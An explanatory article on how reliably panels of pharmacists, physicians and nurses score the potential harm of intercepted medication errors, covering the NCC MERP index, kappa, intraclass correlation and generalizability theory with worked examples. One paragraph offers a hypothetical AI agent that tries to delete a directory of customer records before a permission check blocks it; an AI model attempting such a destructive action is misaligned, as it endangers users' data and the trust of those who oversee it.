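# Reliability of multi-judge panels scoring the severity of medication errors

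## Judging the harm an intercepted medication error could have caused

Medication errors range from a missed iron tablet to a fatal injection, so hospitals and researchers try to measure how serious each error was instead of only counting errors. An error caught in time leaves no injury to examine, so pharmacists, physicians and nurses score the harm it could have done. Two of them will often score the same error differently, so researchers average the scores of several. The reliability of such a panel is roughly how closely the averages from another panel of equally qualified people would match.

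Judges scoring an intercepted medication error have to estimate how much harm it would have caused if it had reached the patient. For example, a doctor prescribes 20 mg of Oramorph, an oral morphine solution. At the ordinary strength of 10 mg per 5 ml, that is 10 ml. A nurse draws up 10 ml of the concentrated solution instead, which contains 20 mg per ml, so the syringe holds 200 mg, ten times the prescribed dose. A pharmacist notices the label and takes the syringe away before the patient receives the morphine.

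The bottles and doses come from *Scoring medication errors using a new system*, a University of Bath survey in which final-year pharmacy students asked health professionals to score 50 errors. In the survey, the patient receives the 200 mg. The nurse and the pharmacist were added here for illustration.

Such interceptions are common. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that one children's hospital found 252 tenfold errors over five years, and that staff intercepted the vast majority before they reached a patient. Almost 30% of the errors would have given the child far too little of the drug rather than too much. Pharmacists caught more of the errors than any other group, according to U.S. Pharmacist's *When Poor Math Skills, Inattention Can Do Real Harm*.

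*Medication errors* (2001) takes from the Washington Post a case in which nobody noticed the error. A physician ordered ".5 mg" of intravenous morphine for a nine-month-old girl after surgery. A unit secretary missed the decimal point and copied the order as "5 mg", and the baby died. Her death is evidence that tenfold morphine errors can kill, but it does not settle how much harm the Oramorph error could have caused. She was an infant and received the drug intravenously, while the other patient would have swallowed it and could have been long used to morphine or never have taken it.

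### Potential harm and actual harm

The usual definition of a medication error comes from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body that urges researchers and hospitals to share one vocabulary. Its *About Medication Errors* defines an error as any preventable event that may lead to patient harm or to inappropriate use of a medicine while a professional, patient or consumer has control of it. The event can happen at any stage, from prescribing and labelling to administration and monitoring. The definition includes events that only *may* lead to harm, so the Oramorph mix-up was an error as soon as the nurse filled the syringe.

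An intercepted error, which many clinicians call a near miss, is one that somebody notices and stops before it reaches the patient. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* found that 88.3% of the 9,046 errors Korean community pharmacists reported between 2013 and mid-2021 were near misses. That share probably overstates how often errors are caught in general, because the pharmacists who filed the reports also caught many of the errors, and an error that nobody notices is never reported. Still, a study of only injured patients would have excluded most of these errors.

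Harm itself has a broad definition. NCC MERP (2022) includes any impairment of the body's physical, emotional or psychological function or structure, as well as pain. Two different quantities then need separate names:

- **Actual harm** is the harm that a patient is known to have suffered from an error.
- **Potential harm** is the harm that an error could be expected to cause if nobody stopped it.

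An error that reaches a patient has both actual and potential harm, and the two can differ widely. If the nurse had given the 200 mg and the patient had slept it off, the actual harm would have been slight, but the potential harm would have been just as high. An intercepted error causes no actual harm from the drug, however dangerous the dose.

An error can also be intercepted after part of the dose has been given. In another case in the University of Bath survey, a patient should have had 10 units of insulin. Somebody read this as 10 ml, which is 1,000 units, and stopped the injection after 2 ml. By then the patient had received 200 units, twenty times the right dose. A judge could score the harm from the 200 units given or from the full 1,000 units, and the scores would differ. A panel needs to know which dose it is scoring before its members' scores can be compared.

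Incident records can omit potential harm entirely. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* is a study of 388 safety reports about injectable medicines for dying patients. In almost half of the reports, staff or carers stepped in to prevent or limit harm. In one quoted report, an out-of-hours service had prescribed an excessive dose of morphine for use as required. The palliative care team spotted it on the chart and had the prescription rewritten. The reporter graded the incident "no harm", and the researchers kept that grade when they reclassified the reports. The grade is correct for actual harm but doesn't show how dangerous the prescription was.

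To judge the harm an intercepted medication error could have caused, reviewers have to reason about what would have happened if it had reached the patient. *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients* reports 341 faulty chemotherapy prescriptions, 329 of which staff had intercepted. Pharmacists assessed 191 that they considered to be without impact, and two independent physicians examined the other 138. The reviewers concluded that 81.4% of the intercepted errors would have had no effect on the patient, 13.4% would have caused temporary damage, 2.6% would have caused permanent injury and 2.6% would have put the patient's life at risk. They estimated that between four and eight of the errors would have been fatal, and could give only a range because these deaths never happened.

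*Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors* (Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues, 2013), a review of the tools used in hospital studies, points out that a researcher who sees an error in progress may have an ethical duty to intervene. Intervening can prevent the harm the researcher would otherwise have measured. Studying old records avoids this problem, but by the time someone identifies the error, its clinical effects may be hard to trace. For reasons like these, 30 of the 40 tools in the review rated potential harm. The reviewers thought these judgements were likely to be more subjective than judgements of actual harm.

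The same problem arises when a safeguard stops an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own. Suppose an agent tries to delete a directory of customer records and a permission check refuses the command. The log then shows the attempt but no consequences. The deletion might have caused a brief disruption if there was a backup, or a permanent loss if the directory held the only copy. This is a blocked action, meaning one that a safeguard stops before it takes effect. As with the medication error the pharmacist intercepted, preventing the harm also removed the evidence of how large it would have been. Ranking blocked actions by severity therefore depends at least partly on people's estimates.

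### A number from 0 to 10, or a letter from A to I

Two kinds of scale recur in research on how well judges agree, and they require rather different judgments. A judge is anyone who scores the severity of a case, and a case is one error as described to the judge.

*A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors* (Dean and Barber, 1999) introduced the 0 to 10 scale for errors whose outcome is unknown. A score of 0 means the error would have no effect on the patient, and 10 means it would result in death. On the University of Bath form, the judge reads a one- or two-sentence description of the error and ticks one of eleven boxes. There is no clinical history, so judges rate the likely significance "for a typical patient" in that situation. They may look things up but don't have to, and the students asked them to do the rating themselves.

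Only the two ends of the scale are labelled. A judge who expects the morphine patient to stop breathing and recover after treatment must decide alone whether that is a 6 or an 8, and a colleague who expects the same course may choose differently. The judge also has to combine likelihood and severity into one number. A 5 could mean moderate harm that is almost certain or a fair chance of death, and the mark doesn't show which the judge meant.

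Asking judges to imagine a typical patient also causes some problems. With morphine, the people at risk are mostly unlike the average patient, such as the very frail. The instruction narrows the choice, but each judge still draws on experience to imagine the patient, so two judges can agree on the pharmacology and have different patients in mind.

The NCC MERP index uses descriptions in place of numbers. The council saw the need for a standard set of categories in 1996 and most recently revised the index in 2022. Its nine categories fall into four bands:

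| Category | What happened | Band |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances had the capacity to cause an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
| C | The error reached the patient and caused no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or intervention to preclude it | Error, no harm |
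| E | Temporary harm that required intervention | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or a longer one | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed intervention to sustain life | Error, harm |
| I | The patient died | Error, death |

For categories E, F, G and I, a judge need only decide that the error "may have contributed to" the outcome, without proving that it was the cause. A flowchart, NCC MERP (2001), presents the index as a series of questions, starting with whether an actual error occurred and whether it reached the patient. Later questions include whether the harm was temporary. An omitted dose counts as having reached the patient, because the patient goes without the drug.

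Most of these questions are about events, so a judge with a good record of the patient's stay can look up whether the patient was kept in longer or resuscitated. The judge must still decide whether the error contributed to these events, but does not have to imagine a patient.

The flowchart puts the intercepted Oramorph error in category B because an error occurred but did not reach the patient. If a pharmacist catches a tablet a month past its expiry date, that error is also category B. The index classifies errors by outcome, as its designers intended, so it cannot distinguish one intercepted error from another.

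Researchers have got round this by asking judges to ignore the interception and choose the category that the error would most likely have reached if nobody had stopped it. Garfield and colleagues found six studies that had used or adapted the index to assess potential harm, although it was designed for actual harm. A nurse can find in the notes whether an error "required intervention necessary to sustain life", but deciding whether it "would have required" that intervention means predicting what would have happened to an imagined patient, much as on the 0 to 10 scale. Readers of a published study need to know which version the judges used, because a "no harm" grade means that no harm occurred under the original wording and that none was likely under the altered one.

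The answers also differ in form. Numbers can be averaged if one accepts that the step from 2 to 3 is worth about as much as the step from 8 to 9, but letters can't be, because there is no midpoint between a C and a G. The order of the letters is also open to dispute as a ranking of severity. A patient whom staff resuscitate and who recovers fully belongs in H, while one with lasting damage belongs in G, and many people would consider the lasting damage worse. Studies that use categories therefore tend to report how often judges choose the same one, while studies that use the 0 to 10 scale can estimate how much a mean would change if other judges had done the scoring.

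### Whether judges would agree, and whether they would be right

Suppose that four judges, working independently, score the intercepted morphine overdose at 7, 9, 6 and 8. These figures are made up and purely illustrative. Their mean is

(7 + 9 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 7.5

and this mean is the panel score, the figure that stands for the severity of the case. The judges must score separately for it to mean much. Had they talked first and settled on 7.5 together, the number would look the same, but nobody could tell from it whether they had started out close together or whether one confident colleague had talked the others round.

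The panel's scores are reliable if four other judges from similar jobs would also score this case near 7.5 and stay close to the first panel on other cases. If the second panel would have given it a 4, the 7.5 mostly reflects which judges were chosen. This is a practical worry because single judges agree poorly in many studies.

A score is valid if it is correct. If all four judges on a panel learned the same rule of thumb, and it overstates how much swallowed morphine reaches the blood, they will all score too high. A second panel taught the same rule will also score too high, so the two panels' scores will agree. The scores are then reliable but not valid, and comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

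It is hard to define what would make a severity score of 7.5 correct. The ideal evidence would be the outcomes of many typical patients who all received 200 mg instead of 20 mg without anyone intervening, but no such group exists, and nobody could ethically create one. Researchers instead use errors that reached a patient and whose outcome was recorded. They ask judges to score these errors without knowing the outcome, then compare the scores with what happened. Dean and Barber included 16 such cases among their 50.

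Checking judges' scores against known outcomes is sensible but limited. Each outcome comes from one patient, who may have been lucky or unusually fragile, so a patient's survival does not prove that a high score was wrong. The cases also come only from errors that nobody caught and that someone thought worth writing up. Judges who score those accurately may be less accurate on the errors that pharmacists catch every week, which have no outcomes to check against.

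Validity is harder to study than reliability. Garfield and colleagues found some measure of reliability for 17 of the 40 tools, in every case from comparing judges with one another, but they found evidence on validity for only five. A reliability study needs only a second judge and a set of cases, which can be intercepted errors.

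## How well single judges agree

A hospital that relies on one pharmacist to score intercepted errors needs to know whether a second pharmacist would have scored them similarly. Researchers test this by giving several judges the same cases and comparing their answers. Suppose that the four judges who scored the intercepted morphine overdose at 7, 9, 6 and 8 also scored four other errors that somebody caught in time. All the scores are made up and purely illustrative:

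| Case | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Panel score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine, ten times the dose | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Warfarin (a blood thinner), double the dose | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Blood-pressure drug prescribed twice | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| One dose of an antibiotic left out | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Antihistamine, double the dose | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

Judge 2 is harsher than Judge 3 on every case except the last. Two judges give the missing antibiotic a 3, and another gives it a 7. Whether this counts as good agreement depends heavily on the measure.

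### Agreement on categories

Most studies ask judges for a category, so the scores first have to be sorted. Let 0 to 3 be minor, 4 to 6 moderate and 7 to 10 severe (these cut-offs are illustrative too). Judges 1 and 2 then compare as follows, with each cell showing a number of cases:

| | Judge 2: minor | Judge 2: moderate | Judge 2: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1: minor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
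| Judge 1: moderate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 1: severe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases that both judges put in the same category. Here it is three out of five, or 60%.

Some of those matches could be luck. Judge 2 calls four cases in five severe, so anyone who often says "severe" will match Judge 2 fairly often without looking at the cases. Kappa corrects for this:

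kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, multiply the shares of cases that the two judges put in each category, then add up the results:

(2/5 × 1/5) + (1/5 × 0/5) + (2/5 × 4/5) = 0.40

kappa = (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.33

The two judges achieved a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. This proportion is called Cohen's kappa, and it is 1 when two judges agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for more than two judges. Many researchers call values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These labels are only a convention, and a "substantial" kappa may still be too low for a decision about one patient.

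Plain kappa also treats all disagreements alike. Judges 1 and 2 were one category apart on the blood-pressure drug and two apart on the antibiotic, but each case simply counts as a miss. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed gap / average gap expected by chance)

If each step between categories counts as one point, the observed gaps add up to three points over five cases, an average of 0.6. The average gap expected by chance, calculated from the same totals, is 1.0. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.6/1.0 = 0.40.

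Merging categories can also raise kappa. If moderate and severe become one category, the judges agree on four cases out of five, chance agreement is 0.56, and kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.55. Neither judge has changed a score, and they now agree about the blood-pressure drug only because the form no longer separates moderate from severe.

### Agreement on numbers

The intraclass correlation works with the scores themselves. For a single judge, it is

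intraclass correlation = variance between cases / (variance between cases + variance from disagreement)

The intraclass correlation is close to 1 when the cases differ a lot and the judges differ little about each one. For Judges 1 and 2, the estimated variance (a measure of spread) is 4.3 between cases and 2.15 from disagreement, so the intraclass correlation is 4.3/6.45 = 0.67. With all four judges included, both variances are 2.0 and the correlation falls to 0.50. This is the single-judge reliability, which describes one judge's score before any averaging.

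These figures do not count a judge's constant leniency or severity as error. If it is counted, the four-judge figure drops to 0.43. An intraclass correlation can therefore be high even when judges clearly differ, depending on which version the researchers chose. In *Development and evaluation of a German Paediatric Trigger Tool (PAED-TT-GER)*, two trained reviewers searched 27 children's records for triggers, which are clues that care may have caused harm. The intraclass correlation for the number of triggers per record was 0.794, although one reviewer found an average of 2.4 and the other 1.7. The reviewers agreed on only about 60% of the triggers they reported.

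Kappa and the intraclass correlation can't be compared directly. The same ten illustrative scores from Judges 1 and 2 gave a kappa of 0.33, a weighted kappa of 0.40, a kappa of 0.55 after merging, and an intraclass correlation of 0.67. A reader who saw 0.33 in one paper and 0.67 in another might conclude that the second pair of judges agreed twice as well.

The measures differ in what they count as agreement. Plain kappa treats scores of 8 and 7 as a match because both are in the severe category, but not 7 and 6, although both pairs are one point apart. The intraclass correlation treats the two gaps the same. Kappa also depends on the number of categories and how evenly the judges use them. The intraclass correlation depends on how widely the cases differ in severity, so adding a few trivial and a few lethal errors to a set of middling cases will usually raise it even if the judges are no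 more careful. Some papers also report the intraclass correlation for the average of several judges, which is higher than the figure for a single judge.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Two judges can agree on almost every case and still have a kappa close to zero. McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, had general practitioners (GPs) search prisoners' medical records for harm that better care could have avoided. Pairs of GPs agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. The GPs judged whether avoidable harm was present, not how severe it was.

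The two published figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.92, because (0.929 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) is roughly 0.12. Chance agreement is that high when nearly all the answers are the same. For example, if two reviewers each report harm in about 4% of cases, chosen at random, they will still agree about 92% of the time, almost always that there was no harm.

A rough reconstruction from the published figures suggests that when one GP saw avoidable harm, the other saw it too only about one time in six. If both reported harm equally often, each would have reported it in about 146 cases, and only about 23 of these would have been the same. The percentage agreement hides this because most of the cases, more than 3,000, were uneventful.

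The same study also compared the GPs with the research team. They agreed on only 69.0% of 335 cases, yet kappa was higher, at 0.37. Chance agreement was about 0.51 this time because yes and no were both common answers. In *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice*, a Dutch review of medical records, three reviewers agreed on the presence of a preventable adverse event in 82% to 86% of records, with a kappa of 0.582. Their percentage agreement was lower than that of the prison GPs, but their kappa was almost five times as high.

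In an extreme case, one judge gives every error the same rating. If moderate and severe are merged into one higher category, the illustrative Judge 4 puts all five errors in that category and Judge 2 puts four there. They agree on 80% of the errors, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0.

*Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors and Developing Safeguards* (Kurttila, Saano and Laaksonen, 2026) compared an expert panel's severity ratings with those staff had originally given to errors in Finnish intensive care units. For three errors involving contraindicated mixtures, the panel chose "no harm" every time, while the original classifiers chose "no harm" for two and "not known" for the third. Kappa was 0.0 even though the two sides agreed on two of the three errors. With so few cases, this kappa is very weak evidence of how well the raters agree.

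Some statisticians prefer measures that are less affected when judges use some categories much more than others. In *Targeting antimicrobial restriction*, Past, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) used kappa alongside two coefficients devised by Gwet, which make less restrictive assumptions about chance and are generally higher than kappa in such cases. One of them, AC1, would be 0.76 for Judges 2 and 4 and, assuming equal reporting, about 0.92 for the prison GPs.

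So the prison study could have reported its chance-corrected agreement as either 0.12 (kappa) or 0.92 (AC1). Kappa is the better guide to whether two GPs would find the same harmed patients, because AC1 mostly reflects agreement about patients who came to no avoidable harm. McFadzean and colleagues interpreted their result much as kappa suggests, saying that the reviewers agreed with each other but did not necessarily detect harm accurately. Severity scales have the same problem whenever serious errors are rare, so reports of percentage agreement also need to give the number of cases in each category.

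### Severity compared with other judgments

A kappa from a medication-safety study may measure agreement on the severity of an event, its type or whether it was preventable. A low kappa for one of these judgments does not show that judges agree poorly on another.

In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events* (2006), Kunac, Reith and colleagues asked three health professionals to review suspected medication events in hospitalised children. The reviewers first classified each event by type. Kappa was 0.73 for adverse drug events, in which a drug injures the patient, but only 0.20 for potential adverse drug events, in which it could have. The 0.20 measures agreement on which events belonged in the second category, not on how serious they were.

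Kappa for seriousness ranged from 0.06 to 0.34 on a seven-point scale, and rose to 0.50 when the researchers reduced the scale to serious and not serious. Kappa for preventability was 0.37. Kunac and colleagues concluded that trained reviewers can assess seriousness reliably, which seems generous, since 0.50 is only moderate agreement on a yes-or-no question. A hospital that wants to rank its errors needs more than that.

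*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider, 2007) reports how consistently people applied the NCC MERP index, which has nine lettered categories. The researchers wrote to 550 contacts of MEDMARX, an American error-reporting system, and received 101 completed surveys. Each respondent assigned 27 written scenarios to the categories. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81), and it made no difference whether respondents used the index alone, a paper flowchart or a computerised one. When the researchers merged the nine categories into six, kappa rose to 0.74.

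This kappa measures agreement on severity category, although the first few letters of the index also record whether an error happened and whether it reached the patient. The merger combined C with D, and E and F with H, so a patient who needed resuscitation fell into the same group as one who needed minor treatment for temporary harm. This matters little for separating harmful errors from harmless ones, but it removes much of the information needed to rank the harmful errors.

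Van Doormaal, Mol and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events*, tested the index on real hospital patients. Five pharmacists and five physicians assessed 30 possible medication errors, using the index for severity and a separate algorithm to decide whether the error had caused the harm. Kappa among the ten judges was 0.25 for severity and 0.36 for the simpler question of whether preventable harm had occurred (categories E to I) or not (A to D).

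The difference between prepared scenarios and real cases can't explain the whole gap between kappas of 0.61 and 0.25. Forrey's respondents read scenarios, while van Doormaal's judges had to work out what had happened to patients with several things wrong at once. Van Doormaal and colleagues suggest that contextual information was hard to assess. But the two studies also used different judges and cases, and kappa depends on the mix of categories. Scenarios written to cover the whole index would probably give a higher kappa than 30 errors from the wards, even with equally capable judges.

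Two other studies from this period are less informative about severity. In *Inter-rater reliability of a classification system for hospital adverse drug event reports*, Haynes, Hennessy and colleagues (2008) had two pharmacists and two physicians classify 150 reports by severity, relation to dose, the process that led to the event and who had started that process. Agreement varied widely across these questions. The researchers described agreement on the processes as "poor to moderate", but this is not a result for severity. In *Reliability evaluation of the adapted National Coordinating Council Medication Error Reporting*, Snyder, Abarca and colleagues (2007) used an adapted NCC MERP index to evaluate computerised prescribing and found the index effective for classifying event type, preventability and severity. But later researchers cited Snyder's paper, together with Forrey's, as evidence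 that unreliable classification hinders research on errors.

In *Inter-rater reliability of medication error classification*, Holmström, Järvinen and colleagues (2018) studied HaiPro, a Finnish reporting system in which staff describe an incident in writing and a local classifier, usually a nurse on the unit, categorizes it. One researcher reclassified 288 randomly chosen medication errors from these descriptions. The researcher and the local classifiers agreed closely on whether the event was a near miss or an actual error (0.83) and fairly closely on the type of error (0.63), but much less on whether the patient had been harmed (0.21) and on the severity of the outcome (0.18).

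Some of that disagreement may have arisen because unit nurses knew things that nobody wrote down. Many of the accounts also had too little detail to be classified fully. But two researchers who worked from the same accounts and had clarified the instructions together also had trouble agreeing on severity. In a sample of 96 errors, their kappa was 0.36 for severity and at least 0.41 for each of the other 40 questions.

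In three other studies, the same judges rated both severity and something else. Reviewers in *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients*, a Japanese study, agreed almost perfectly on whether a drug had injured a patient but much less on how severe the injury was. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* (2026) found a similar gap among Chinese pharmacists and attributed it to the subjectivity of judging clinical impact. The Dutch reviewers in general practice did not show this gap.

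| Study | Kappa for severity | Kappa for another judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Kunac and colleagues | 0.06 to 0.34 | 0.73 (a drug injured the patient) |
| Holmström and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.83 (near miss or actual error) |
| *The epidemiology of adverse drug events and medication errors among psychiatric inpatients* | 0.43 | 0.96 (a drug injured the patient) |
| *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* | 0.42 | 0.86 (outcome of the problem) |
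| *Prevalence and consequences of patient safety incidents in general practice* | 0.634 | 0.642 (type of incident) |

The figures within a row are still not perfectly comparable, because the questions have different numbers of categories. But the severity question in the Japanese study had only two answers (significant, or serious and life-threatening), so a long list of options can't explain the drop from 0.96 to 0.43.

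### Potential harm and actual harm on the same scale

Most of these severity ratings concern errors that reached a patient. Intercepted errors might be harder to rate because the judges have no outcome to look at. Garfield and colleagues' 2013 review includes one comparison, based on a scale that Folli and colleagues published in 1987 for errors in children's hospitals. Kappa was 0.67 to 0.89 when judges used the scale to rate actual harm, and 0.32 to 0.37 when they used it to rate potential harm.

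The gap is large and in the expected direction, but the reviewers warned against drawing strong conclusions from it because the figures come from separate studies with different assessors. A fair test would have one group of judges rate the same errors twice, first without the outcome and then with it.

The review also shows that the evidence is thin. Of the 17 tools with any account of reliability, seven had only a description and just ten had a statistic. Five of those ten had a kappa above 0.7, including the six-category version of the NCC MERP index. Taken alone, these five values would suggest that judges agree rather well.

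### Why some studies find close agreement

Several recent studies also report high kappas for severity. In *Drug-related problems and their predictors in pediatric community-acquired infections* (2026), a second pharmacist in Pakistan independently classified a random tenth of the problems that the first had found, and kappa for NCC MERP severity was 0.82. The first pharmacist had already checked the problems against reference standards and taken the complex cases to a specialist, so the second may have worked from better-checked cases than a judge on a busy ward would.

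Joint practice also improves agreement. For *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists applied the same classification to the same children's records and met to discuss their differences. They began collecting data independently only after their lowest kappa for potential severity had reached 0.76. A year later, the lowest kappa was 1.0. This preparation is sensible for a research team, and the results show that high agreement on potential harm is possible. But the pharmacists had to reach the 0.76 kappa before starting, so it doesn't show how well others would agree without the preparation.

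Agreement between two judges also depends on which two are chosen. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers independently judged whether 50 adverse drug reactions had been avoidable. Kappa ranged from 0.12 to 0.75 across pairs and was 0.31 for the whole group. The reviewers were judging avoidability, but agreement on severity can vary between pairs in the same way.

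Two people who work together may also develop habits that outsiders don't share. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team reviewed the records of 25 patients twice, a year apart, to decide whether an adverse drug event had occurred. The team's two sets of decisions agreed well (kappa 0.74), but its agreement with another team was much lower (kappa 0.24). In *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009) had two physicians review each record from Dutch hospitals and settle their disagreements by discussion. This did not make the assessments more consistent from one pair to the next.

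A judge can score the same written case differently on different occasions. In Williams and Ashcroft (2009), *Medication errors: How reliable are the severity ratings*, 40 health professionals rated the severity of nine written scenarios on two occasions. Ratings varied widely both within and between professions, and the same people gave markedly different ratings the second time.

A loose definition of agreement can make a panel look more united than it is. The seven experts in the Finnish potassium study reached "consensus" on the severity of 42 of 47 errors (89%). Consensus meant that at least 70% of them chose the same band of a shortened scale, or that the middle half of their ratings spanned no more than one point. Several errors met only the second criterion, with just four of the seven experts (57%) choosing the same band. When Kurttila and colleagues compared the panel's median rating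 with the original classification, kappa was 0.34, and the panel rated the error as more serious in most of the disagreements.

### How low single-judge agreement is

Single judges agree poorly on severity under ordinary conditions, where they work independently on real cases without training to a set standard. Most kappas in such studies fall between about 0.2 and 0.45, with exceptions at 0.06 (Kunac's lowest figure) and 0.634 (the Dutch general practice study). With prepared scenarios, fewer categories or judges who have practised together, 0.6 to 0.8 is realistic, and some pairs do better. The studies from 2026 are consistent with this pattern, with values that include 0.34, 0.42 and 0.82.

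The range of agreement is less certain for intercepted errors. Results for potential harm alone run from 0.32 on the Folli scale to 0.76 and above for trained pharmacists, with few in between. Untrained judges probably don't agree better about harm that never happened than about harm recorded in the notes, so a hospital should probably expect agreement near the lower end until it has tested its own staff.

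Researchers cannot use these kappas to work out how many judges a panel needs to score errors from 0 to 10. A kappa of 0.3 might come from judges who rank the errors in much the same order but draw the line between moderate and severe in different places, in which case averaging a few scores would help a lot. It might also come from judges who disagree about which errors are dangerous. To distinguish the two, researchers need every judge's actual scores on the same set of cases.

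## Separating differences between cases from differences between judges

Generalizability theory uses every judge's scores on the same cases to separate a judge's consistent harshness from disagreement between judges about which errors are dangerous. Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, and most guides to it still deal with students and examiners. Here the medication errors take the place of the students because they are what researchers want to tell apart. Bloch and Norman (2012) point out in *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* that the thing measured need not be a person. If people rate hamburgers, for example, the study measures the hamburgers and the people are the judges.

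The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = grand mean + case effect + judge effect + remainder

The grand mean is the average of all the scores. The case effect is how far a case's severity moves its scores above or below that average, and the judge effect is how far a judge's harshness or leniency usually moves the scores that judge gives.

The remainder is the variation that the other parts don't explain. Some of it is interaction between the case and the judge. For example, a pharmacist who once saw a patient stop breathing after a morphine error may score opioid errors especially high but be no harsher than colleagues on anything else. The rest is noise, such as a misread dose or a tick in the wrong box. If each judge scores each case only once, researchers can't separate the interaction from the noise, so they estimate the two together.

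The variance component of each of the three effects is the size of that effect's variation. When judges rank errors alike but differ in harshness, the judge component is large and the remainder is small, whereas disagreement about which errors are dangerous makes the remainder large.

Classical test theory, the older approach, divides a score into a true score and a single error term. That term combines a judge's harshness, unusual opinion of one drug and lapse of attention. Peeters (2021), in *Moving beyond Cronbach's Alpha and Inter-Rater Reliability*, describes the result as one index in which all the error is confounded. Researchers can still study the sources one at a time, by comparing judges in one study and asking a judge to score the same cases twice in another. But Bloch and Norman object that the resulting coefficients come from different samples and are hard to compare, when people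 need to know which sources of error are large.

A hospital needs to know whether a pharmacist's scores are off by the same amount in every case, because the remedy depends on it. If one pharmacist scores everything two points too high, the hospital can subtract two points. That won't help if the pharmacist scores opioid errors too high and insulin errors too low.

Generalizability theory replaces the true score with a universe score, the average a case would get from all the judges who could have scored it. This average, like any reliable score, can be wrong.

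### Estimating the variance components

Suppose that three judges score four intercepted errors, A to D, from 0 to 10. The scores are made up and purely illustrative, chosen so that the arithmetic is easy:

| Case | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Judge mean | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

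The grand mean is 5. Case A averages 2, so its effect is −3. Judge 1 averages 3, so that judge's effect is −2. The predicted score for Judge 1 on case A is therefore 5 − 3 − 2 = 0. The judge gave it a 2, which leaves a remainder of 2.

Doing this for every score gives the following remainders:

| Case | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −2 |
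| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judges agree completely about case D once we adjust for how harshly each judge usually scores, because their scores of 6, 8 and 10 differ by exactly as much as their averages do.

The next step is to calculate a mean square for each source, which measures how much the effects vary. For cases, square the four effects and add them up, then multiply by 3 because each case mean comes from three scores. Finally, divide by the number of cases minus one:

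cases: 3 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / (4 − 1) = 60 / 3 = 20

For judges, the effects are −2, 0 and 2, and each judge mean comes from four scores:

judges: 4 × (4 + 0 + 4) / (3 − 1) = 32 / 2 = 16

Six of the remainders are 2 or −2 and the others are 0, so their squares add up to 24. The divisor is the number of cases minus one times the number of judges minus one:

remainder: 24 / (3 × 2) = 24 / 6 = 4

The mean squares for cases and judges are not yet variance components, because both contain some of the remainder. Even if four errors were equally severe, their averages would differ a little, since the remainders of three judges rarely cancel out exactly. On average, the mean square for cases equals the remainder component plus three times the case component. The mean square for judges equals the remainder component plus four times the judge component. Working backwards gives the estimates:

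remainder component = 4

case component = (20 − 4) / 3 = 5.33

judge component = (16 − 4) / 4 = 3

The three components add up to 12.33, the estimated variance of a single score. About 43% of it comes from differences between the medication errors, 24% from differences in the judges' harshness and 32% from the remainder. Correcting for harshness would therefore remove less than half of the disagreement between these judges.

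The divisors are easy to get wrong. Bloch and Norman give the same formulas and apply them to a synthetic test in which 60 students take ten forms, but the student component they print, 4,329, comes from dividing by nine instead of ten. Dividing by ten gives 3,896, which lowers the reliability from 0.84 to 0.82. The error has little effect there, but with three judges, dividing by two instead of three would raise the case component from 5.33 to 8.

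An estimated variance can also be negative, even though a true variance is never below zero. If the three judges had all averaged 5 and the remainders had stayed the same, the judge component would have been (0 − 4)/4 = −1. Researchers usually set a negative estimate to zero. A negative judge component suggests that the judges differ little in harshness, or that the study was too small to detect the difference.

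In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists rated the same 400 descriptions of harm to patients, using a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Most of the variance in their ratings came from differences between the cases, and much less came from the raters' stringency or its interaction with severity.

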